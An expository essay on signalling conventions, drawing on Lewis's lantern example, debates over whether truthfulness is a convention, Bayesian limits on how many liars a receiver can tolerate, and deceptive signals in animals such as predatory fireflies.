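# Signalling conventions under lying and distrust, and deception between communicating agents

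## How a shared signal gets its meaning

A signalling convention is a practice that gives a signal its meaning. Senders use the signal only in certain circumstances, and receivers act on the expectation that they will do so. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard example in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells it. The sexton of a Boston church knows what the redcoats are doing. He hangs no lantern in the belfry if they are staying home, one if they are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea. Paul Revere, who sees only the belfry, accordingly goes home or warns people of an attack by land or by sea. Philosophers, economists and biologists study these conventions with a small mathematical model called the signalling game. The model also helps with the harder question of what happens to a signal when some senders gain by misusing it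 and some receivers stop believing it. This question arises for people, animals and AI programs that exchange messages.

*David Lewis on Convention*, by Lepore and Stone, traces Lewis's lantern example to Longfellow's embellished poem of 1860. According to Old North (2020), the church where the lanterns hung, Revere proposed the signal to alert riders across the river, which puts him on the sending side. Lewis's point still holds. A lantern has no effect on troops and no natural connection with boats. Two lanterns meant "by sea" because one party hung them in that case and the other relied on it, and the opposite code would have worked just as well.

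### The simplest signalling game

If we leave out the case in which the troops stay home, two states remain, land and sea, each with probability 1/2. The sender observes the state and sends one of two signals, one lantern or two. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and prepares for either a land attack or a sea attack. Both parties get a payoff of 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. Sending a signal does not reduce the sender's payoff.

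A strategy is a complete plan for a player, so the sender has four (two codes, plus "always one lantern" and "always two") and the receiver also has four. Each cell below gives the expected payoff, which is the same for both players.

| Sender's plan | Receiver: one = land, two = sea | Receiver: one = sea, two = land | Receiver: always land | Receiver: always sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land: one; sea: two | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
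| Land: two; sea: one | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only their own. The two cells with a payoff of 1 are the best equilibria, and Lewis called them signalling systems. In a signalling system, each state has its own signal and the receiver always takes the right act. Anyone who changes strategy alone does worse. If the sexton always hangs one lantern, the payoff falls to 1/2, and if he swaps the code while Revere keeps to the old one, it falls to 0.

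The four cells at the bottom right are also equilibria, but poor ones. If the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always prepares for land, Revere is right only when the troops come by land, so the expected payoff is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. Neither man can improve this alone. If the sexton varied his lanterns, Revere would still ignore them, and if Revere watched the belfry, he would see one lantern whatever the troops did. Economists call this kind of uninformative equilibrium babbling. A sexton who hangs lanterns at random produces another version of it. The other eight cells with a payoff of 1/2 are not equilibria, because in each of them one party could raise the payoff to 1 by switching to the matching code.

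A signal helps less when one outcome is more likely than the other. If the troops come by land with probability 0.9, Revere can ignore the belfry, always prepare for land, and be right 90 percent of the time, so even the best possible code adds only a tenth to his payoff.

### Lewis's two definitions of convention

The payoffs don't determine which of the two codes the sexton and Revere should use. Each wants to use whichever one the other is using. In *Convention*, Lewis called such situations coordination problems and held that people solve them through expectations about one another. These expectations may come from explicit agreement, precedent, or one solution standing out as obvious. In Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, the telephone system cut off every local call after three minutes. Residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited.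 The reverse rule would have worked almost as well, and so would having the older person call.

People must be sure enough of what others will do to justify the risk of relying on them. In one of Lewis's tables, a player gets 3 if both players choose the first option but loses 26 if he alone chooses it. If he chooses the second option, he gets 1 if the other player does too, and otherwise 0. He should choose the first option only if he is more than 90 percent sure that the other player will. Lewis also imagined a millionaire who offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10, but who keeps the money if even one does not. Lewis would keep his $10, even though all thousand would gain if everyone sent the money.

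His considered definition of 1969 covers a regularity in what the members of a population do in a situation that keeps coming up. In plain words, the regularity is a convention if:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do;
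5. some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have served, in that everyone would have preferred general conformity to it on the same proviso.

Lewis added that all this must be common knowledge in the population, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The sexton hangs two lanterns because he expects Revere to read them as "sea", and that expectation draws on what he thinks Revere expects of him. But Lewis remarked that we rarely have expectations beyond about the fourth order.

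If the first clause is read strictly, a single lie would stop a language from being a population's convention. Lewis therefore settled on a version that allows occasional exceptions, and he treated conventionality as a matter of degree, measured by how far a population satisfies the clauses. He wrote that "A man lying in Welsh is using Welsh, but he is violating its convention." The man's lie can deceive people only because others generally follow that convention.

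The definition fits lantern signals better than ordinary conversation. Lepore and Stone observe that a single lantern could equally well mean that the British are coming by land or be an order to prepare the land defences, because the game ties each signal to both a state and an act. Conversation rarely has that structure. Someone who hears that the bridge is closed may take another road, telephone a friend or do nothing, and the speaker need not have any of these in mind. The normal response to an assertion is to believe it, but believing is not an action, and in 1969 Lewis had defined conventions as regularities of action. His fourth clause also fits belief poorly, since it is doubtful that people conform to a practice of believing one another because of preferences about their own beliefs.

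"Languages and Language" (1975) widened Lewis's definition of convention so that regularities of belief could count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it replaced the clause about preferences with a requirement that expecting others to conform gives everyone a good reason to conform too. That reason may be practical. For example, a speaker may tell the truth because she wants her hearers to know it. The reason may also be epistemic, meaning a reason to believe something. For example, a hearer may believe the speaker because people in their community generally tell the truth.

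With this change Lewis could define what it is for a population to use a language. He defines a language as a function that assigns to each sentence the set of possible situations in which the sentence is true. There are infinitely many such functions, most of which no population uses. A population uses a particular language if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language, sustained by an interest in communication. Speakers are truthful in a language if they try not to utter sentences that are false in it, so an honest mistake does not breach the convention. Hearers are trusting if they believe that the sentences other speakers utter are true in it. Truthfulness corresponds to the sexton's plan in the game and trust to Revere's, and each gives a reason for the other. It is disputed whether trust does give speakers a reason to be truthful, because a speaker who wants her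 hearers to be wrong has no such reason.

### Signals without deliberation

Lewis described people who reason about one another's reasoning, but later work found that signalling systems can arise among much simpler agents. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied signalling through evolution and learning, and applied Lewis's game to creatures from bacteria to apes. This work often uses the replicator dynamics, a model of a population in which strategies with above-average payoffs become more common. Simon Huttegger proved that under this process the game with two equally likely states leads to one of the two signalling systems. The table shows why babbling is fragile in that game. Departing from it doesn't lower an agent's payoff, so the population can drift, and once the lanterns correlate even slightly with the state, receivers who heed them do better than those who don't. If one state is much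 more likely than the other, a slight correlation isn't enough to give receivers who heed the lanterns an advantage, and Huttegger found that some populations then end in uninformative equilibria.

Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, in *David Lewis in the Lab* (2018), tested these predictions on students at the University of California, Irvine. They ran 20 sessions, each with six senders and six receivers, whom a computer randomly re-paired every round. In one treatment, the sender saw either @ or ! and chose to send # or %. The receiver saw only the symbol sent and guessed the original one. The symbols had no natural order or obvious links, so nobody could guess a code in advance. After each round, participants learned only what had happened in their own pair. They earned $4 for a success and $1 for a failure in each of two rounds drawn at random from each treatment.

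With two equally likely states, all four groups developed a code, and most participants were following it by the thirtieth of 60 rounds. The codes were seldom perfect. One sender kept sending the same signal in both states even though every receiver in the group was distinguishing the two. When one state had probability 0.7, seven of eight groups reached a signalling system or something close to it. Receivers in those seven groups guessed right about 90 percent of the time in the last ten rounds, compared with the 70 percent they would have achieved by ignoring the signals. The eighth group fell into the uninformative equilibrium. When the probability was 0.9, four of eight groups failed to reach a signalling system. With three equally likely states and three signals, only three of ten groups arrived at a robust code, though success rose in all ten over the session.

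These results are good evidence that people can settle on a code without agreeing on one, but weaker evidence about how meaning began, because the students already had a language and the instructions called the sender's choice a "signal". Bruner and colleagues also simulated groups of 12 agents that learned by simple reinforcement, repeating successful choices more often. The simulated agents needed an average of 6,789 rounds to reach 95 percent of the possible success in the game with two equally likely states, and 43,993 in the game with three states. The students settled on a code so much faster that they must have brought something to the game, probably the habit of expecting signals to mean things.

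How much people reason in such games remains an open question. *How signaling conventions are established* (Cochran and Barrett, 2020) reports that participants tended to follow a "win-stay/lose-shift with inertia" rule, meaning that they kept what worked and were somewhat slow to change what failed. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Robert Hawkins and colleagues (2023), who used a model in which each party draws inferences about the other to explain the codes that people develop with particular partners. Common knowledge seems unnecessary for a signal to get started, since the Irvine students could not see what happened outside their own pairs, and bacteria know nothing about one another's expectations. Lewis's definition is better read as an account of what sustains a convention among people who reason about one another and could therefore decide,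 by the same reasoning, to abandon it.

### Lies, deception and the shared interest

A lie is a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. A sexton who hangs one lantern, the signal for land, while believing that the troops are coming by sea has lied, even if Revere is asleep and never sees the signal. Deception has several competing definitions, but provisionally it means leading a receiver away from the truth to the sender's advantage. The sexton could deceive Revere by hanging the correct number of lanterns if he knew that Revere had the code backwards.

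Neither lying nor distrust has any point in this game, because the two players win and lose together. Lewis did not require interests to match that closely, but he considered only situations in which common interest predominates, meaning that the players' payoffs differ little within any one outcome compared with how much payoffs differ between outcomes. In two of his tables, the largest difference is 0.5 within an outcome and 1.5 between outcomes. Where conflict was substantial, he did not call even a stable practice a convention. For example, if everyone at a party dresses alike, but many of the guests would love to have a few badly dressed people to sneer at, the uniformity is an equilibrium but not a convention by his definition.

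Signalling between people often falls outside that limit. A sexton paid by the British would get a payoff of 1 exactly when Revere prepared for the wrong attack. If Revere trusted the lanterns, the sexton could get that payoff every time by hanging the wrong number.

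## The objection that a reason to lie destroys the convention

The sexton in British pay is an awkward case for Lewis. The sexton wants the convention to survive because he needs Revere to go on trusting the lanterns. On Lewis's account, expecting Revere to conform should give the sexton a reason to conform too, but it gives him a reason to hang the wrong number of lanterns.

### The argument and its authors

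Spelled out for language in general, the objection runs as follows:

1. A convention lasts because expecting others to conform gives each person a good reason to conform.
2. Under a convention of truthfulness and trust, a speaker expects her hearers to believe what she says.
3. If she wants them to believe the truth, that expectation gives her a reason to be truthful. If she wants them to believe something false, it gives her a reason to lie.
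4. Speakers often want their hearers to believe something false. Truthfulness and trust therefore don't sustain themselves in the way Lewis's definition requires.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the convention of truthfulness with driving on the right. Drivers, too, have a reason to conform only if they want to avoid a collision, but virtually everyone wants that, while wanting to deceive is a normal part of conversation. The objection doesn't apply to the hearer's side of the convention, because a hearer who expects speakers to be truthful has a reason to believe them, whatever he would like to be true.

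The encyclopedia lists four philosophers who doubt that a convention of truthfulness and trust exists: Wayne Davis, Bernard Williams, Max Kölbel and Stephen Laurence. Davis and Williams objected that it is hardly obvious that speakers generally tell the truth or that people generally trust one another. The encyclopedia presents the argument above about reasons as a further objection that someone could raise even after granting both points, and doesn't attribute it to anyone in particular. Kölbel started from the fact that lies, answers to exam questions and haggling are all common, and concluded, according to Pinto's *Conventions and Linguistic Communication* (2001), that Lewis would need indefinitely many further conventions to accommodate them. Laurence explains what makes a language a population's own along lines suggested by Noam Chomsky. Chomsky thinks of a language as a system of rules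 that speakers tacitly know, and sees no special tie between language and convention.

The objection from Davis and Williams, about how often people lie, is independent of the argument about reasons to lie. Their objection would not apply to a population in which nobody had ever lied, but members of that population could still have reasons to start.

### What a lie pays when receivers trust

Suppose the receiver believes every signal. The sender gets 1 for telling the truth and 1 + *t* for lying, where *t*, which can be negative, is what the sender gains from the receiver's mistake. In the original lantern game the sender gets 0 for a lie, so *t* is −1. The sexton in British pay gets 1 more from a lie than from the truth, so for him *t* is 1. Truthfulness is a best reply to trust only if *t* is zero or less, and at exactly zero the sender has no preference.

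More trust strengthens whichever reason the sender already has, to lie or to tell the truth. If the receiver believes the signal with probability *b* and otherwise ignores it, lying brings the sender *b* × *t* more on average than telling the truth. When *b* rises from 0.5 to 1, the honest sexton's expected loss from lying and the bribed sexton's expected gain both double from 0.5 to 1.

Driving has no counterpart to the bribed sexton. A driver has more reason to keep right as more drivers do so, whereas a speaker tempted to lie has more reason to lie as more hearers come to trust. Suppose a fraction *r* of drivers keep right, and a driver gets 1 for passing an oncoming car safely and 0 for a collision. Keeping right has an expected payoff of *r* and keeping left has one of 1 − *r*, so the advantage of keeping right is 2*r* − 1. This is 0.8 when nine drivers in ten keep right and 1 when all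 do.

Most speakers are tempted to lie only some of the time. Suppose lying would raise a sender's payoff by 2 on one occasion in ten and lower it by 1 on the other nine, and that receivers always trust her.

| Sender's policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always tell the truth | 1 |
| Always lie | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3 |
| Lie only when lying pays | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 |

If she had to choose between the first two policies, she would tell the truth, which may be why truthfulness looks self-sustaining at first. But anyone who can recognise a tempting occasion can adopt the third policy, which beats complete truthfulness however rare those occasions are. Pinto overlooks this in his defence of Lewis. He writes that a speaker who expects to be trusted, and who intends to communicate something, has excellent reasons to be truthful. But a liar also expects to be trusted and intends to communicate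 something, so these are reasons for truthfulness only if the speaker wants to communicate what she believes.

The selective liar fails the preference clause of Lewis's 1969 definition of convention, because she would rather be the exception. She also fails the reasons clause of his 1975 definition, because on one occasion in ten the expectation that others will conform gives her a reason not to.

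Lewis's 1969 definition rules out a convention of telling the truth except when lying benefits the speaker. It requires people to prefer that everyone conform, and hearers would rather speakers told the truth then too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes accounts by Robert Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf that in effect drop this requirement. On such an account, selective truthfulness might count as a convention, as long as lies stayed rare enough that hearers kept believing speakers.

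### Lewis's own answers

In "Languages and Language", Lewis described a serious communication situation as one in which the speaker knows whether a sentence is true, the hearer does not know but wants to, and the speaker wants him to know. Neither has any other comparably strong wish about whether the speaker utters the sentence, and all this is common knowledge between them. If the convention covers only such situations, *t* cannot be positive, because the speaker wants the hearer to know the truth.

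Lewis had already similarly excluded temptation from one of his examples in *Convention*. People divide up grazing land so that each can count on having one portion to himself, and Lewis stipulates that nobody ever thinks it in his interest to help himself to another's. The struggle, the harm to neighbours, the bad example and the general loss of confidence always seem to outweigh the gain.

Restricting the convention to serious communication accounts for the cases on Kölbel's list. An examiner already knows the answer to her question, and a haggling buyer doesn't want the seller to know how much he would pay. Neither is a serious communication situation, so Lewis doesn't need an extra convention for each. But the restriction also excludes the tempted liar. The bribed sexton doesn't want Revere to know how the troops are coming, so his false signal doesn't breach a convention that covers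 only serious communication. This is hard to reconcile with Lewis's remark that a man lying in Welsh violates the convention of Welsh.

Lewis's analysis still holds in this narrower range of cases. The restricted convention may also be enough to fix what signals mean, since senders and receivers can establish a code on the occasions when they want the same thing. It is much less help to a receiver deciding whether to believe a particular message, because Revere, for example, cannot tell from the lanterns whether the sexton wants him to know the truth.

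Lewis also tolerated exceptions. Pinto notes that Lewis allowed "almost everyone" to replace "everyone" in all the conditions of the 1975 definition, and argues that occasional lies are therefore no evidence against the convention. A particular lie can be explained by some further reason the speaker had for deviating. In Pinto's view, Lewis could not accommodate systematic untruthfulness, because nobody could interpret people who practised it.

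If lies are uncommon, this answers Davis and Williams. If temptation is uncommon too, it also answers the argument about reasons, because almost everyone then has a reason to conform on almost every occasion. However, lies cluster where people gain by lying, and in haggling, for example, that may be most of the time. Lewis's analysis holds among people whose interests mostly agree, and no wording of the definition can guarantee that they do.

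Lewis's other answer concerns obligation. He considered the objection that truthfulness among decent people is a social contract. He agreed that it is, but saw no reason it couldn't also be a convention. UC Santa Cruz's *Short Writing Assignment 5* (2014) required students to explain how it could be both, and whether decent people would then have two different reasons to be truthful or one reason regarded in two ways.

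One possible answer is that bad conscience lowers a decent speaker's payoff from lying by *d*, to 1 + *t* − *d*. If *t* is 2 and *d* is 3, her payoff from lying is 0 and she tells the truth. If *d* is only 1, that payoff is 2 and she has more reason to lie. In *Convention*, Lewis treated promises similarly, saying that someone who feels bound by a promise has a second, independent incentive to keep it. But he added that a person who would keep a promise no matter what others did has removed the coordination problem rather than solved it.

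A speaker who would tell the truth even among liars is not following a convention, because her reason doesn't depend on what other people do. If she feels bound to be truthful because others have been truthful with her, her obligation depends on their conformity and fits Lewis's 1975 definition. Her duty is then also her reason for following the convention, and Lewis's analysis holds among people whose conscience outweighs their temptation to lie.

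Lewis also argued that conventions tend to become norms, but this argument fails for someone tempted to lie. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, each person sees that others expect and prefer him to conform, and that conforming would satisfy his own preferences too. Other things being equal, people ought to do what satisfies both their own and others' preferences, and those who don't can expect punishment, reproach or distrust. But conforming doesn't satisfy the tempted liar's own preferences. Other people may still punish him for lying, but then he stays honest because he fears punishment rather than because he expects to be trusted.

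### What speakers owe one another

People lie to each other all the time, and the practice of asserting things seems to be doing fine. Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, uses this observation to reject the reply that liars damage a language they themselves need. In a large community, a single liar doesn't threaten the convention, so a speaker who cares only about keeping the language going has almost no reason to avoid a lie that benefits them.

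Berstler argues that the liar is unfair to everyone who speaks the language. The argument rests on a principle from the philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls. When people restrain themselves under the rules of a just and mutually advantageous practice, those who benefit from their restraint ought to follow the rules too. In Berstler's example, members of a university department take turns bringing snacks to a weekly tea. Someone who eats every week but never brings anything is unfair to the others, even though the tea would go on regardless.

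The principle applies only if the practice is cooperative, beneficial and reasonably just, and people take part voluntarily. Berstler argues that truthfulness in a language meets all of these conditions. Voluntary participation looks the most doubtful, since hardly anyone could live without language. Berstler replies that people can opt out if they stop speaking and stop believing or interpreting what others say, and that almost nobody does so because language is so useful.

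One of Berstler's own cases shows how far fairness can go against self-interest. A defendant at a show trial will be sentenced to death if she testifies truthfully and only reprimanded if she lies. Berstler judges truthfulness by the burden people could reasonably anticipate from taking part in the practice, and by that measure it is plainly worth it. This explains why even the defendant has a duty to be truthful, but her *t* is still enormous. Berstler claims only that a speaker always has one extra reason not to lie, not that this reason always outweighs the others. Fairness therefore makes *d* greater than zero but leaves open whether it is greater than *t*.

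People can also deceive one another while respecting this duty. Judith finds her brother Quentin's cake disgusting but tells him it is the best dessert she has had all week. Her only other dessert that week was a burnt baking experiment, but Quentin takes the remark as a compliment, as she knows he will. On Berstler's account, the convention covers what speakers assert, and Judith believes what she asserted. She has probably done something wrong, but she hasn't been unfair to other speakers. If everyone behaved like Judith, the convention of truthfulness would be fully intact, but hearers would still often end up with false beliefs.

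Berstler's argument assumes, following Lewis, that the convention exists and perpetuates itself, so it cannot prove this to someone who denies it. The duty of fairness could apply to any cooperative practice with rules, including one that doesn't meet Lewis's definition of a convention. The duty therefore does more to sustain the regularity than to support Lewis's analysis, and only to the extent that people act on it.

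### Communication before strategy

Another reply is that the objection starts from the wrong picture of speech. Amadae (2011) read Lewis's book as implying that norms arise strictly from instrumental rationality, that is, from people choosing whatever best serves their ends. Amadae (2018), in *Game theory, cheap talk and post‐truth politics*, contrasts this view with that of the philosopher John Searle. She presents Lewis and the game theorists as holding that people signal truthfully when their interests align and deceive when they calculate that false information will serve them better.

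Her example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players get 50 each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Even if both announce that they will cooperate, both will still defect, because the announcements don't change the payoffs.

Searle holds that communicating already involves intending to make meaningful statements that can be judged against how the world is. A liar tries to pass off a false statement as true, which Amadae calls "ostensibly contradictory". Lying can work only because the liar relies on conventions that presuppose truthful use.

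Lewis could accept that last point, since his liar in Welsh also depends on other people's truthfulness. But someone can depend on a practice without having a reason to follow it, as a counterfeiter depends on genuine banknotes and still prints false ones. Searle's account explains how words keep their meaning in a lie, but it doesn't change the payoffs for a speaker tempted to lie. It also rejects Lewis's explanation of why people tell the truth, so it cannot rescue his analysis.

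Amadae also suggests that the norm of truthfulness may weaken if people come to think of communication as cheap talk, meaning costless messages that bind no one and that nobody can verify. She offers this as a tentative hypothesis about "post-truth" politics after 2016, and concedes that nobody can prove that changes in ideas change what people do. She also warns that electronic communication puts people in contact with agents who may be anonymous or artificial and who give no assurance that they are truthful. If she is right, truthfulness survives partly because most speakers don't calculate what they will gain from each remark, so it would have less support among agents that did.

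### Precedent without reasons

The philosopher Ruth Millikan rejects the idea that conventions need reasons to sustain them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she holds that a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce largely because of the weight of precedent. Loosening a stuck jar lid in hot water is not a convention, even though children learn it from their parents, because people do it because it works. Eating with chopsticks in one place and forks in another is a convention. People may follow precedent because they lack imagination, want to conform or prefer to play it safe with what has worked. Tyler Burge holds the less extreme view that inertia, superstition and ignorance keep conventions stable alongside enlightened self-interest.

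If truthfulness is a habit of this kind, speakers whom trust gives a reason to lie may still tell the truth, since they may never stop to consider that reason. Millikan's account can thus keep the regularity while abandoning Lewis's explanation of it. This is only a weak reply to the objection, though, because people can copy lying as easily as honesty. Where traders have always overstated what they paid for their goods, precedent will favour overstating it.

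Precedent does more to explain how a signal keeps its meaning when the sender lies. On Millikan's account, someone reproduces an earlier pattern if a different earlier pattern would have led them to act in a correspondingly different way. The bribed sexton meets this condition even while he lies. He wants Revere to expect the troops by land, so he hangs one lantern, because one lantern has meant land. If the code had been reversed, he would have hung two.

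Davis's own theory of meaning also supports this view. On a simplified version of it, a word has meaning because people conventionally use it to express a certain idea. Liars have good reason to keep to that convention, because a lie cannot deceive a hearer who doesn't understand it. The bribed sexton wants Revere to have a false belief about the troops and Revere wants a true one, but both want Revere to know what one lantern is supposed to mean.

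The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Language Use Without Conventions* that a population can use a language without having a convention of truthfulness and trust in it. He imagines a country where strict laws ban every language except the state's. The people there would be using the state language, but their practice would not be a convention by Lewis's definition. If Schwarz is right, people would still be speaking a language even if the objection from lying defeated Lewis's analysis.

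Even so, meaning cannot be entirely independent of truth, least of all in a code as simple as the lanterns. Suppose the sexton lied every time, hanging one lantern when the troops were coming by sea and two when they were coming by land. A newcomer who had only the record of lanterns and troop movements would conclude that one lantern meant sea, and would be right every time, because lying without exception amounts to using the opposite code. The sexton can keep deceiving people with one lantern only if troops have come by land after it often enough that people still take it to mean land.

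## How much lying a signal can carry before it is ignored

A receiver can tolerate some liars, because a signal that is sometimes false may still be better than none. How many he can tolerate depends on how likely the reported event was beforehand and how much a mistake would harm him. A small extension of the lantern game gives the number.

### When some of the sextons are bribed

Suppose Revere relies on many sextons. The troops come by land with probability *p* ≥ 1/2, and otherwise by sea. A share λ of the sextons are paid by the British and swap the signals, hanging two lanterns for land and one for sea. The other sextons are sincere. Revere knows *p* and λ but can't tell which sextons are sincere.

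Let *p* be 0.8 and λ be 0.1, and imagine 1,000 nights. The troops come by sea on 200 of them, and on 180 of those a sincere sexton hangs two lanterns. They come by land on the other 800, and on 80 of those a bribed sexton hangs two lanterns. Revere therefore sees two lanterns on 260 nights, and the troops really are coming by sea on 180 of them, or 69 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result:

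probability of sea, given two lanterns = (1 − *p*)(1 − λ) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − λ) + *p*λ]

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, Revere should prepare for a sea attack only when this probability exceeds 1/2, which happens exactly when λ is below 1 − *p*. Comparing how often he is right gives the same limit. He is right with probability 1 − λ if he follows the lanterns, since he is then right whenever the sexton is sincere, and with probability *p* if he ignores them and always prepares for land. The table keeps *p* at 0.8.

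| Share of liars (λ) | Probability of sea, given two lanterns | Right if he follows the lanterns | Right if he ignores them | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Follow |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Ignore |

Even when 30 percent of signallers are liars, two lanterns raise the probability of a sea attack from 0.20 to 0.37. Revere learns something from them, but not enough to change what he does. One lantern remains highly credible, since the troops then come by land about 90 percent of the time, but he would have prepared for land anyway. Lying therefore matters because it weakens the signal for the less likely event, the only signal that could have changed his decision.

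### What a false alarm costs

Mistakes are seldom equally bad. Suppose that preparing for a sea attack, rather than for land as usual, gains Revere *G* if the troops do come by sea and loses him *C* if they don't. He should then act on two lanterns only while λ is below

(1 − *p*)*G* / [(1 − *p*)*G* + *pC*]

With *p* at 0.8, *G* at 1 and *C* at 4, the limit is 0.2 / 3.4, or about 0.06. The receiver now ignores the signal at a share of liars that would not have stopped him following it when the stakes were equal.

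| Probability of the event | Gain from a correct response (*G*) | Loss from a false alarm (*C*) | Largest tolerable share of liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 4 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1 | 0.34 |

Liars have many more chances to report a rare event falsely than sincere senders have to report it truly. If false alarms are also very harmful, one liar in 400 senders can be enough to make the alarm useless.

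The last row shows the opposite case, in which responding needlessly does little harm but failing to respond to a real threat is dangerous. With 10 percent liars, only about 8 percent of these alarms would be true, but the receiver should still respond to every one. Animal alarm calls are often like this. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, note that most of the alarm calls in some species are false, and Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, attribute deceptive warning calls to the high risk of ignoring a true one. Pied babblers, for example, defend themselves better by heeding the alarm calls of drongos, another bird. According to *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, they must also tolerate the false alarms that drongos give to steal their food.

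The limit never rises above one half. If a missed sea attack were so disastrous that Revere would prepare for one without any signal, seeing two lanterns would not change his plans. A single lantern would be the useful signal, since it would mean he could safely prepare for a land attack instead, but he would ignore it if enough signallers lied.

### Why reading the signals backwards doesn't last

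If 90 percent of the sextons were bribed, Revere could take two lanterns to mean land and one to mean sea, and he would be right 90 percent of the time. But the bribed sextons want him to be wrong. Once they noticed what he was doing, they would stop swapping the signals, and the sincere sextons would start swapping them to be understood. Revere would then be right only 10 percent of the time. He could go back to the original reading, but the sextons would switch again.

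While most senders are liars, no code can become stable, because they will choose whichever signal misleads the receiver under his current reading of the lanterns. He can stop having to switch readings only by ignoring the lanterns, which makes him right 80 percent of the time. With 60 percent liars, reversing the signals wouldn't help him even before the senders adapted, since he would be right only 60 percent of the time. Reversal works reliably only with senders that don't react, such as a faulty gauge that always shows the opposite of the truth.

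### Ordinary senders who lie occasionally

Revere's best policy is the same whether a tenth of the sextons always swap the signals or every sexton swaps them on one night in ten, because λ is 0.1 in both cases. λ is also 0.1 if a fifth of the sextons swap them half the time. Fallis and Lewis make the same point in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* about an imaginary species in which some signals misstate the sender's type. If 22.2 percent of the signals from one type of female are false, every such female may send a false signal 22.2 percent of the time, or 22.2 percent of them may always do so.

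The selective liar from the previous section, who was tempted on one occasion in ten, would therefore keep Revere's trust when *p* is 0.8 and the stakes are equal, but not if he lost four times as much from a false alarm as he gained from a true one.

A single average is enough only if the receiver can't tell when the sender is tempted to lie. Skyrms and Barrett describe field experiments in which researchers put pieces of banana on platforms for capuchin monkeys. Some subordinate monkeys gave the urgent call for a predator on the ground, then grabbed the fruit when a dominant monkey jumped away. The false calls made nearby dominant monkeys flee about 40 percent of the time, and when the dominant monkeys fled, the caller got more food about 70 percent of the time. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, report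 that listeners frequently ignore these calls during competition for food. Either the false calls sound slightly different or the monkeys take the circumstances into account. If they take the circumstances into account, a high λ near contested food need not affect how they respond to the same call elsewhere.

Liars can also save their lies for the occasions that matter most. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, matched receivers either with human senders who wanted them to decide wrongly or with machine senders that always told the truth. Each match lasted 20 periods, one of which counted more than the others, and after every period the receiver learned whether the sender had lied. Some of the human senders told the truth until the important period, then lied. A sender who lies once in 20 periods has an average λ of 0.05, but a receiver who relied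 on that average would believe the lie in the period that counted most.

### Lies that succeed while they are rare

So far λ has been fixed, but a successful lie gives others a reason to try it, so λ can grow until receivers stop responding. When *p* is 0.8, a bribed sexton makes Revere act wrongly every time while Revere follows the lanterns, but only 20 percent of the time once Revere ignores them. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection: the success of a behaviour depends on how common it is. It can keep lying rare even when nobody punishes liars.

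Predatory fireflies are the standard example. A male *Photinus* firefly flashes as he flies, and a receptive female of his species answers from a perch. Females of several species in another genus, *Photuris*, also answer him, and try to eat him when he arrives. In *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (2024), Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues report 92 observations of predatory females, made over 210 hours in a Mexican forest. In 83 of these, the female exchanged signals with at least one male, and the more exchanges she had, the more males came within 5 centimetres of her. But only nine of the 92 observations, or 9.8 percent, ended in a capture.

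The males seemed wary of the signal. They often hovered within a metre of a predator for several minutes, exchanging flashes without coming closer, whereas they flew directly to females of their own species. When a predator moved towards them, they dropped several centimetres out of reach. The predators pressed their lanterns against leaves, possibly to hide their size. Maquitico and colleagues explain the low success rate by the life–dinner principle. Prey that fails to escape dies, whereas a predator that fails only misses a meal, so selection to escape is stronger than selection to catch.

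Caution also lets a male tolerate a higher share of false signals. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the harm of being eaten is 20 times the benefit of a mating. If every approach to a predator were fatal, he should respond only if predators produced less than about 5 percent of the answering glows. If caution reduced his risk to one death in 25 approaches to predators, without losing him any matings, that limit would rise to about 56 percent.

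The 9.8 percent is the share of observations in which a female caught something. It is not an estimate of λ, because nobody counted what share of all answering glows came from predators. The researchers didn't mark the females, so they may have watched some on several nights, and they probably missed some early captures. Capture rates also vary widely. The entomologist James Lloyd had earlier recorded rates of 4, 9, 20 and 54 percent for one predatory species hunting four kinds of prey. The field study supports the claim that males guard against the false signal, but it doesn't show that this keeps the predators' numbers down.

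Researchers also dispute whether lying settles at a low level in models of fighting animals. In Magnus Enquist's game, two animals want the same resource, and each knows whether it is weak or strong but not whether the other is. Both send a free signal before deciding whether to fight. A weak animal that signals strength scares off honest weak rivals, but there are fewer of these as bluffing spreads. Helgesen and colleagues found no mixture of honest animals and bluffers in their simulations and concluded that no working model of one existed. Számadó's *When honesty and cheating pay off* (2017) defended earlier findings that the two can coexist in this game.

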